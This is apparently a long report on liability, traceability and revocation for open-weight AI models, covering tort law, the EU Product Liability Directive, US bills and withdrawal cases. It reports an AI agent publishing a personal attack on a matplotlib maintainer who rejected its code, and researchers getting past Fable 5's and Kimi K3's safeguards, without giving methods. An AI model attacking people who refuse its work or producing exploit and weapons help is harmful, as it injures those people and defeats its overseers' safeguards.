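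Investigators cannot query a fraudster's private model, so fingerprinting methods that rely on a model's responses cannot find it. These methods are more useful against a company that sells access to a model in breach of its licence, the problem Gloaguen and colleagues set out to solve. In a fraud case, fingerprinting becomes useful once the police have the suspect's computer, because it can support the claim that the model on the disk wrote the messages.

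### Why a perfect match does not name the user

Suppose a watermark proved that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had written a scam email. According to Casper and colleagues, Hugging Face records more than three million downloads of this model a month. Many of those will be repeat or automated downloads, but the police would still have a very large number of possible users and no names. A match to a closed model would be much more useful because it would lead them to a company with account records.

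A developer could in principle give each downloader a differently marked copy. It would have to verify every downloader's identity, and once someone re-uploaded their copy, the mark would no longer identify a single user.

A large scan of computers running Ollama shows how far outsiders can get by starting with the machines instead. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. In January 2026, security researchers at SentinelLABS and Censys published results from 293 days of scanning for these open servers. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 servers in 130 countries. Nearly a third were in China, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*.

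These servers were not all online at the same time. About three quarters of all sightings came from 13% of the servers, and 36% appeared only once in the scans. In May 2026, the security company Cyera separately estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed (NewMaxx, 2026), but comparing the two figures is not a reliable way to measure growth. Both figures also omit private servers, which a careful criminal would use.

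SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of the servers as anonymous, but that figure is a poor estimate of how many owners a court could identify. It means that the researchers could not classify the type of network, such as home broadband or a cloud service, for 16% or 19% of the servers, depending on the method. The police might still be able to trace some of those owners. For a server known to be on a home broadband network, researchers still don't know who the owner is, though the network does suggest which internet provider could look up the customer.

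The owner may also be innocent. Anyone who finds an open server can use it without a password. If the model can operate other software, as it could on nearly half of these servers, the resulting traffic may appear to come from the owner's home. SentinelLABS calls this identity laundering. The software flaw that prompted Cyera's estimate creates a similar problem with hosted accounts, because it let intruders read keys for other services from a server's memory. If an intruder used a stolen key, the host's records would show the key owner's name.

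Knowing which model was used would not have narrowed the search much among these servers. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common families however the researchers counted, and 48% of the servers held a model in the same compressed format.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him personally. Willison (2026) noticed that the agent's profile on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code, was full of crab and lobster emoji. This was a clue that the agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its own through a computer.

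Shambaugh's evidence was the agent's public activity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* (Shambaugh, 2026), he shows that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. That is good evidence that software was posting, but little evidence of who had set it up or whether they had ordered the attack. Shambaugh called the agent untraceable.

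The operator then came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* dates this to mid-February. According to Shambaugh's account of what the operator disclosed, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent did.

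The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they had sent the agent only short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also published the instructions that set the agent's personality, which included "Don't stand down". Shambaugh could not check any of this against private logs. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He had found clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them. The operator was still unnamed when he wrote that post.

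"Untraceable" is probably too strong. GitHub would normally have an email address and network records for the account, and the model providers probably had account and payment details. Using several providers made it harder for any one of them to notice a problem, but gave investigators more companies to ask. Shambaugh's posts mention no lawsuit or court order, so the case is better evidence of what a skilled victim can learn without legal powers. If the operator had run the model at home, GitHub would still have had its records, but there would have been none from model providers.

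### What the victim can expect to recover

Police do not usually need to know which model a criminal used. A fraudster has to receive the money somewhere, and banks keep records of who opened an account and where the money went next. Phones and laptops hold messages and browsing histories. Email services and internet providers can connect an address to a customer, and accomplices may talk to police. Self-hosting a model removes none of this evidence, although a careful criminal can hide some of it in other ways.

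Even a fraudster the police catch may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court awards. This is bad for victims and weakens deterrence. Someone with $5,000 who risks causing a $1 million loss can immediately lose at most $5,000 in damages, though a court may be able to take some of their later earnings. Insurance solves this problem for many car accidents, but policies generally exclude deliberate wrongdoing. Prison remains a threat if the police can find the person and have jurisdiction.

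The following example is illustrative, and all its probabilities are invented. A fraudster uses a model to impersonate a supplier and persuades a small firm to send $100,000 to the wrong bank account. The firm's prospects are

expected recovery = loss × chance of identification × chance of proof × share collectible

where each factor assumes that the previous step has succeeded.

Suppose that investigators can identify the fraudster from ordinary evidence, such as bank records and phones, 30% of the time. If the fraudster used a hosted account, investigators can also try the host's records. They have a 50% chance of learning which company to ask and, if they do, an 80% chance that its records lead to a real person, so this second route works 40% of the time. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%. With a self-hosted model, the chance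 of identifying the fraudster stays at 30%. Suppose also that the host's stored prompts raise the chance of proof from 60% to 80%, and that the fraudster can repay a quarter of the money in either case.

| | Hosted account | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of identification | 58% | 30% |
| Chance of proof | 80% | 60% |
| Share collectible | 25% | 25% |
| Expected recovery | $11,600 | $4,500 |

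The chance of identification falls most, by almost half, while the chance of proof falls by a quarter. A perfect watermark would widen the gap in identification between the hosted and self-hosted models. Investigators could use it to learn which company to ask about the hosted model's text, raising the chance of identification to 86%. The chance would stay at 30% for the self-hosted model's text, because the watermark would identify only the model.

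The gap also depends heavily on the other evidence. If the fraudster used their own bank account, so that ordinary evidence worked 80% of the time, the expected recoveries would be $17,600 with a hosted account and $12,000 with a self-hosted model. If an anonymous smear campaign caused the same loss but involved no payment, ordinary evidence might work only 5% of the time, and the expected recoveries would be $8,600 and $750. The missing operator therefore matters more in cases like Shambaugh's than in most frauds.

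In all these versions, even a firm that identified the fraudster with certainty and proved its case would recover only $25,000, because the fraudster cannot repay the rest. Legal fees would come out of that. A firm that expected to recover $4,500 would probably not hire a lawyer, and would have to hope that the police took the case.

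## Is the developer liable for what others do with released weights?

A victim who cannot find the person who ran the model, or who finds someone with no money, will look for another defendant. The developer is the obvious choice because it is easy to find, decided to publish the weights, and may be worth billions of dollars. In the United States, the victim could probably sue the developer for negligence, but the case would be hard to win. No court appears to have decided such a case yet.

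The lawsuits so far over harm linked to AI models concern hosted services. Ramakrishnan (2026) cites more than a dozen in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, and in all of them a company ran the model itself. The best known is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over her son's suicide. In 2025 the judge allowed the main claims to go ahead, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Courts have also ruled on copyright claims over open-weight models, including one by writers whose books Meta used to train Llama. Those cases are about what the developer copied, so they offer little guidance on harm that a stranger does with the finished model.

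### Negligence, one element at a time

Negligence is the only kind of civil liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today, according to Ramakrishnan. Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to break into a hospital's network. The attack disables some equipment, and a patient is badly injured. To win damages, the patient has to show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a type of harm that the law compensates.

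Duty is probably the easiest of these. American courts generally expect people to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and this can include taking care not to help a criminal cause that harm. In 2008, for example, Florida's Supreme Court held that an organisation storing anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill people.

Courts are more reluctant to hold a business liable when it sells something ordinary. A car dealer does not have to check that its customers have driving licences, even though some will drive badly. A developer would argue that its model is more like a car than like anthrax, since most people use it for harmless work. That argument gets weaker as models get better at hacking, especially if the developer's own tests showed what the model could do.

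To show breach, the patient has to identify something a reasonable developer would have done differently. Such a developer might have tested the model with the safeguards removed, given it to network defenders before everyone else, or kept the weights private. The safeguards may not help the developer's defense much because, as Ramakrishnan notes, anyone with a little technical skill can train them away.

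But a court also has to consider the benefits of release. Outside researchers can study the model, and organisations can use it without sending confidential data to anyone. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the July attack because the closed ones refused its requests. Ramakrishnan thinks releasing a model with strong hacking abilities could sometimes be right, if it helps defenders more than attackers.

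Causation is harder to prove. The patient first has to show which model the attacker used, and the developer of an open-weight model has no logs that would show this. Even if the patient proves this, the developer can reply that the attacker would have done the same thing with another free model. This reply is weakest for the first developer to release a model with a new ability and gets stronger for each developer that follows.

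The patient must also show that the developer's particular wrongdoing caused the injury, not just that the model did. If the developer skipped a safety test, for instance, the patient must show that the test would have made a difference, perhaps by leading the developer not to publish the weights.

Courts sometimes relax these requirements when they would defeat a whole group of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz*, a federal court said that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. California's Supreme Court went further in a case about DES, a drug given to pregnant women that later harmed their daughters. The daughters could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover from the manufacturers according to market share. This would be difficult to do for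 AI models because, unlike DES pills from different manufacturers, they differ in what they can do, and download figures are a poor guide to which ones criminals prefer.

### The hacker in the middle

In American law, the developer's most natural defence, that somebody else committed the crime, does not automatically succeed. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law that judges often follow, another person's crime does not prevent a defendant from being liable if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. If publishing the weights was negligent because of the risk that hackers would use them to attack hospitals, the developer could not avoid liability for such an attack by blaming the hacker.

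A developer has a better defence if someone else has heavily modified its model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly trains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed as a result. He doubts that any court would make the original developer pay unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. He is arguing against strict liability, but a developer could use the same example in a negligence case.

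Liability would depend heavily on how the model was modified. Any developer can foresee that people will remove a model's refusals, because people do this to almost every popular open-weight model. It is harder to foresee that somebody will train the model on a private collection of attack tools. If the attacker merged several models, the patient might struggle to show that the defendant's model contributed significantly to the attack.

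If a user gives a harmless instruction and the agent attacks a hospital by itself, the developer might want to blame the agent. A 2025 California law, Assembly Bill 316, prevents defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or did not cause the harm.

### Harm that negligence law does not cover

Now suppose the attacker injures nobody at the hospital but steals money and publishes embarrassing records. Negligence law compensates purely financial and emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so the victims may have no claim against the developer, however careless it was. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem".

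He proposes that courts extend the developer's duty to cases in which an AI agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. This would help a customer whom a company's AI sales agent defrauded on its own initiative, but it is less clear that it would help someone cheated by a human fraudster who used a model to write the emails. Fraud and smear campaigns are among the most likely misuses of a language model and among those for which a negligence claim against the developer is weakest.

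### Products liability and free downloads

A victim may instead sue under products liability law, which can make a company liable for selling a defective product. For some defects, the victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. American courts don't yet agree on whether software is a product, but the judge in *Garcia* held that the chatbot was one.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that products liability covers only sales and other commercial distribution. In his example, a teenager downloads a model that encourages self-harm because its developer did not test it properly. If the developer gave the model away to increase demand for something else it sells, a court could treat the release as commercial. If the developer had no commercial motive, products liability almost certainly would not apply, but negligence still would. Negligence also covers a developer that lets a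 thief steal its weights, or whose unreleased model causes harm during internal use.

Courts could stretch products liability to cover free releases, but he warns that hobbyists could then be liable for defects that only the original developer could have found. Everyone in the chain of distribution is normally liable for a defective product, and that could include a hobbyist who put a small free app online using the downloaded model.

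This gap probably matters less for the most capable open-weight models. Moonshot AI sells access to Kimi K3 and requires large hosts to sign a commercial agreement, so it would have trouble presenting the release as a gift. A university or volunteer group could make that argument much more convincingly. Even where products liability applies, it can help victims only slightly more than negligence does, because a claim that the whole design was unsafe often involves the same weighing of risks and benefits.

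### Does it matter that the model was free?

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues against the assumption that open-source developers have automatic immunity. He compares this immunity to charitable immunity, a now discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits by people they had injured. In his view, a developer's generous motives and good works do not excuse it from taking care.

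Choi's earlier article, *Tainted Source Code* (2025), makes the comparison more concrete with donated food and blood, which can poison or infect the people they are meant to help. Judges traditionally gave donors no special treatment, and legislatures later added limited protection. US federal law, for example, shields people who donate food to charities in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, likewise wants open models to meet the same standards as closed ones, with a narrow exception for non-commercial research.

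Ordinary open-source software has nevertheless largely escaped liability. Choi attributes this partly to its culture and licences, and partly to the difficulty of suing scattered, often anonymous volunteers who make no money from their work. These practical obstacles mostly disappear when one large company trains and publishes a model. The company's licence may disclaim responsibility, but a hospital patient who has never downloaded the model has not agreed to the licence.

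However, liability could discourage companies from publishing models at all. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that uncertain liability rules disadvantage open developers even if the same rules apply to everyone, because a company that still controls its model can comply more easily. It lists California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont among the states that have tried to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification by others. If capable models stay closed as a result, everyone else will depend on a few companies for them.

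This is a serious disadvantage, particularly while nobody can say what "reasonable care" requires of a developer before it publishes weights. But some of it arises because a developer without control of its model has fewer ways to prevent harm. Choi's argument against automatic immunity is convincing, but it doesn't establish how much risk a developer may reasonably take for the sake of openness, which is what the parties would dispute in court.

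### The argument for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, thinks that negligence law requires too little of developers. He favours strict liability, under which the developer would pay for certain harms no matter how careful it had been. American law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

Weil argues that advanced models may cause harm in ways that nobody knows how to predict or prevent. A victim who had to name a precaution the developer should have taken would then be unable to do so. Models are also so opaque that the victim may be unable to trace the injury to a particular mistake. If developers had to pay for harm even without proof of a mistake, they would release a model only when they expected its value to exceed the harm.

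Ramakrishnan replies that the decision to release a model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to take. A developer that said it could not have made its model safer would therefore still face the question of why it released the model.

Existing strict liability law also fits misuse badly. The test in the most recent Restatement is whether an activity remains highly dangerous even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, which a hacker plainly doesn't. For similar reasons, courts have generally refused to hold gun sellers strictly liable. The Restatement also excludes activities in common use, so the claim would get weaker as more developers released dangerous models. Strict liability would fit better if an agent caused harm while its user was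 behaving sensibly. A legislature could also change these rules.

The other main objection is that strict liability could deprive the public of useful AI. A developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but receive only part of the value, especially with open weights, because most users pay it nothing. The developer might therefore withhold a useful model, or make it refuse harmless requests about medicines or computer security. Weil proposes rewarding the benefits separately, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could target such subsidies precisely enough to make up for the specific abilities that developers would hold back.

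Neither strict liability nor negligence works well when the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does slightly better, because a bankrupt company loses the same amount under strict liability whether it causes one trillion dollars of damage or five, while under negligence extra care might protect it from liability. Weil would instead allow punitive damages in smaller cases where the developer had also risked a much larger disaster that nobody could pay for, so that it pays for that risk before such a disaster happens.

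### Does giving up control reduce the risk of being sued?

Open release makes some harms more likely, but it also makes it harder for victims to prove which model caused them. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a reason to choose open release, the riskier option. He thinks the problem is worse under strict liability, because under negligence a court can find that the choice to release openly was itself negligent.

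Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that an attack would cause $100 million of damage. If the model is hosted, there is a 1% chance of the attack and an 80% chance that the victim can prove which model was used. Publishing the weights doubles the chance of an attack to 2% but cuts the chance of proof to 20%. The developer's expected liability is

damage × chance of attack × chance of proof × chance that the court finds a breach

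and under strict liability the last factor is always 1. Suppose also that a court would find a breach 10% of the time for the hosted model.

| Rule | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| Negligence, with a 60% chance of breach for open release | $80,000 | $240,000 |
| Negligence, with a 15% chance of breach for open release | $80,000 | $60,000 |

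Under strict liability, open release is the cheaper option here, although it is twice as likely to lead to an attack. Under negligence, it becomes the more expensive option only if a court is more than twice as likely to find a breach for the open model, which means a chance above 20%. Ramakrishnan's argument therefore depends on judges and juries demanding a stronger justification because of the loss of control, and nobody knows yet whether they will.

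A company that keeps control of its model also collects information that can be used against it in court. OpenAI's staff received several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, and a court could ask why they did not act on them. A developer that has published its weights will receive fewer warnings about particular users and can do less in response, so most of its legal risk comes from the decision to publish.

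### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will replace rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The victim must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

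The Directive doesn't mention model weights. A developer could argue that a file of numbers is only information, which the Directive excludes, but this would be hard to argue for a company that publishes the weights with everything needed to run them.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer makes or supplies it outside a commercial activity. The activity is commercial if the developer charges for the software or takes users' personal data in exchange, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Putting the software on a public repository does not by itself make the activity commercial.

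Kimi K3, for example, might not qualify for the Directive's open-source exemption. The Directive's introductory text describes open-source licences as letting anyone run, change and redistribute the software. Moonshot's licence requires some large companies to sign a separate agreement first, so K3 may not be open-source in this sense. The release may also be commercial, because Moonshot sells access to the same model. A court would have to decide whether giving away the weights is part of that business.

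If a company sells a product containing an exempt model, a victim can sue the company for defects in the model, though the model's original developer remains exempt. This liability gives the company a reason to check the model. The company is also usually easier to find than the author of a free download.

### Who could claim, and for what?

Only individuals can claim under the Directive. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and loss of data, unless the property or data was for professional use. The injured hospital patient might therefore have a claim, but the hospital could not recover its own costs, nor could a small firm recover $100,000 it had sent to a fraudster.

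The patient would still have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts take reasonably foreseeable use into account, which can include some misuse. A general-purpose model is not obviously defective just because a criminal can use it to attack strangers, any more than a kitchen knife is defective because someone can use it to stab a person. A model that encouraged its own user to commit suicide would be a much clearer case of a defect. If the patient proved a defect, the developer could not reduce its liability by showing that the hacker had also contributed to the harm.

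### Changes after release

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it to others counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. A company that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and sells the result could therefore be liable for it. The original developer may still be liable for a defect that existed before the modification. If a hobbyist strips the safeguards and gives the result away, the exemption for open-source software may protect the hobbyist, and the victim would then have no one to sue over a defect the hobbyist introduced.

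A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence is narrower if the manufacturer still controls the product, which includes being able to update it. A company that runs its own model can therefore be liable for an update that makes the model dangerous, or for failing to supply one that would have kept it safe.

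The developer's liability is less certain after an open release. It can still publish a corrected version, so it arguably keeps some control in the Directive's sense. But it cannot make anyone install the correction, and under the Directive's introductory text, a manufacturer is not liable when the owner fails to install an available update. Giving up control therefore reduces the developer's liability for later problems but does not remove its liability for defects in the weights it published.

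### Evidence and presumptions

The Directive makes it easier to obtain evidence. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose what it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of damage.
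- An obvious malfunction during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

A court must also presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from that defect. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows they are likely. The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

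These rules could help a victim get the tests that a developer ran before publishing its weights, but not logs that the developer never had. A patient who doesn't know which model the hacker used still doesn't know which company to sue.

### National law and foreign developers

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. They generally cannot make its rules stricter or more lenient, so a government cannot simply remove the open-source exemption. They have some choice over whether a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company.

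National negligence law still applies alongside the Directive, including to exempt open-source models. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released in November 2026, before the new Directive's cutoff of 9 December, so the old rules probably apply to them. Those rules do not clearly cover software. A lawyer might argue that each later download is a new product on the market, which would bring copies downloaded after the cutoff under the new Directive.

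The leading open-weight developers are in China, which makes it even harder to hold them liable. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the Directive lets a victim sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the victim can sue a company that stores and ships the product. But downloading a model may involve none of these parties. The victim may have a better chance against a European company that sells a product built on the model. In the United States, a court first has to decide that it has authority over the foreign developer. If the victim wins, they may then have to persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment.

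### Bills in the US Congress

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is poorly suited to suing developers. Its crimes depend on what a person knew or intended, and it expressly excludes negligent software design from the civil claims it allows. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that it may be unclear how existing law applies when an AI agent carries out the hack.

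Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change this with their AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction on 1 October 2026, the day after Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. The bill would amend the Act to make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, and 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a separate test for each:

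- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy has said that executives might even go to prison.

The test for developers would be difficult to apply to open weights. Developers of leading models should know by now that their models can hack, so most cases would turn on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. If a court looked only at the safeguards in place at release, a developer could comply by training the model to refuse harmful requests. But if the safeguards had to survive deliberate removal, no developer could be confident of complying, because researchers have not found a reliable way to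 build safeguards that do. 葉 also reports that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3 to give dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

It also matters who counts as the developer of an agent. A person might combine weights from one company with an agent program such as OpenClaw. The company that trained the model, the programmers who wrote the agent program and the person who combined them could each say that someone else developed the agent.

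The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would change civil law more broadly. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. This would settle the argument over whether software is a product. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes a provision that would make developers liable when their failure to take reasonable care causes harm.

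Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft she released in March 2026, goes further. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, including for financial and reputational harm. A company that deploys a model would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it, which resembles the EU's approach to derivative models. If the original developer and the deployer both contributed to the harm, the victim could recover the full amount from either, so a solvent developer might have to pay the share of a deployer that can't.

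The newest proposal is the CLAIM Act from Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties include people like the hospital patient, who never used the model and has no contract with anyone who did.

None of these proposals has become law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's support for new AI regulation as at odds with much of his party and the White House. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

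## Can access be taken away after release?

A lawsuit can take years. If people are using a model to attack hospitals today, stopping it matters more than deciding who pays. Revocation means ending the ability of one user, or of everyone, to use a model after they have had access. There are four ways to attempt it:

- Close an account. The company that runs the model refuses further requests from that customer.
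- Withdraw the model from everyone. A company that runs every copy can switch the model off, while a company that has published the weights can only delete the download page.
- End a licence. The user loses the legal right to use the model but keeps the files.
- Make the copies stop working, wherever they are.

Any host can close an account, but only on its own service. Whether the other three work depends much more on who holds the weights.

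### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them.

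Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day. The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Americans could in principle have kept their access, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore cut off everyone's access to the two models, while keeping its other models available.

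Willison's (2026) post about the announcement, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, records when he lost access to the model. He could still use Fable 5 at 9:01pm, and he ran a script that sent it "hi" about once a minute. The model answered the 36th message, but the 37th, at 9:59pm, returned an error message recommending an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. He lost access four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

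The shutdown also cut off software that other companies had built on the model, because none of it had its own copy. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that might be sending requests to Fable 5 in the background. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had offered Fable 5 through their cloud services, and Anthropic had to restore access there separately.

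| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21pm | The order arrives |
| 12 June, 9:59pm | Willison's script loses access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud companies to follow |

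The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports user complaints that the model had got worse.

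The US government attached conditions when it lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

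Anthropic complied with the order but thought it was a mistake. Because it controlled every copy, Anthropic could remove the model from everyone, restore it to a selected few, and then return it to the public with a new classifier that no customer could decline. The government could also bargain over the terms, because Anthropic was still able to restore access. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people could have kept using their copies without the classifier, and the company would have had much less to offer in a negotiation.

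### When Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5

The AI company Runway published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator, on Hugging Face, and they became very popular. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes why campaigners wanted them removed. Stanford researchers had found hundreds of pieces of child sexual abuse material in the model's training data, and people were using such models to make more. Some had fine-tuned their own versions to produce images of particular victims.

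Runway's download page disappeared at the end of August 2024. Hugging Face said it had not removed the page and referred questions to Runway, which did not reply to IEEE Spectrum. Runway probably decided to remove it. ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* that the model came down days after a researcher, David Evan Harris, asked the company why it was still public.

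Copies stayed available throughout. IEEE Spectrum found the model and hundreds of derivatives on Civitai, another site for sharing models. An account with no connection to Runway had posted a copy on Hugging Face itself by 7 September. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers another copy, which it describes as "hash-identical" to Runway's file, meaning that the two files have the same digital fingerprint.

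Runway's page had received more than six million downloads in the month before it disappeared. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page listed 2.98 million monthly downloads for the replacement in January 2025, 3.77 million in April and 2.36 million in November. Many of these will be automated or repeat downloads. The fall from six million is weak evidence that the withdrawal reduced use, since the model was getting old and people could download it elsewhere. But with more than two million downloads a month, the model was still in wide circulation over a year after the withdrawal.

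The withdrawal did cause some inconvenience, because software that looked for the model at its old address stopped finding it. In July 2025 a user asked for help in aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, and another user replied with the address of the replacement. People who didn't want to download anything could also pay a host to run the model. Replicate still offered it in January 2026 for about five cents a run.

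Runway's case shows only what a developer can do alone. Hugging Face could have removed the copies from its own site, but there is no sign that it tried. Civitai went further in 2025, when pressure from payment processors led it to ban models designed to imitate real people and delete at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". They also built a website where anyone could enter a model's original name and get a link to the disguised copy.

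Roughly a tenth of the deleted models turned up in this one collection, and others may have survived elsewhere. The ban probably made many of them harder to get, but the people who saved these models were the ones who wanted them most. The great majority of the models depicted female celebrities, whose likenesses people had been using to make sexual images without consent.

A repository can look for re-uploads by comparing fingerprints. Researchers at the University of Zurich had recorded the fingerprints of the models Civitai deleted, so Hugging Face could have searched for exact copies under any name. But Comfy-Org also offers a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that stores each number less precisely. A search for the fingerprint of Runway's file would miss this version, though it should produce very similar pictures.

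Withdrawal should work much better when users have their own reasons to stop using the model. If a developer found that its medical model sometimes recommended dangerous doses, most hospitals would replace it as soon as they heard. But the developer would have difficulty telling them all, because it doesn't have a list of everyone with a copy.

### What ending a licence does

A licence lets people do things the developer could otherwise try to forbid, such as copying the weights or selling a product built on them. If the developer ends the licence and someone carries on, the developer may be able to sue for damages or seek a court order to stop them. It can also ask a repository to delete that person's uploads. Its legal case might be weaker if it relied on copyright alone, because courts have not settled how far copyright protects model weights.

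If a developer ends a user's licence, the copy of the model that the user has already downloaded still works just as well. The threat of losing the licence therefore matters only to users whom the developer can find and who have something to lose in court, such as a large host but not an anonymous fraudster.

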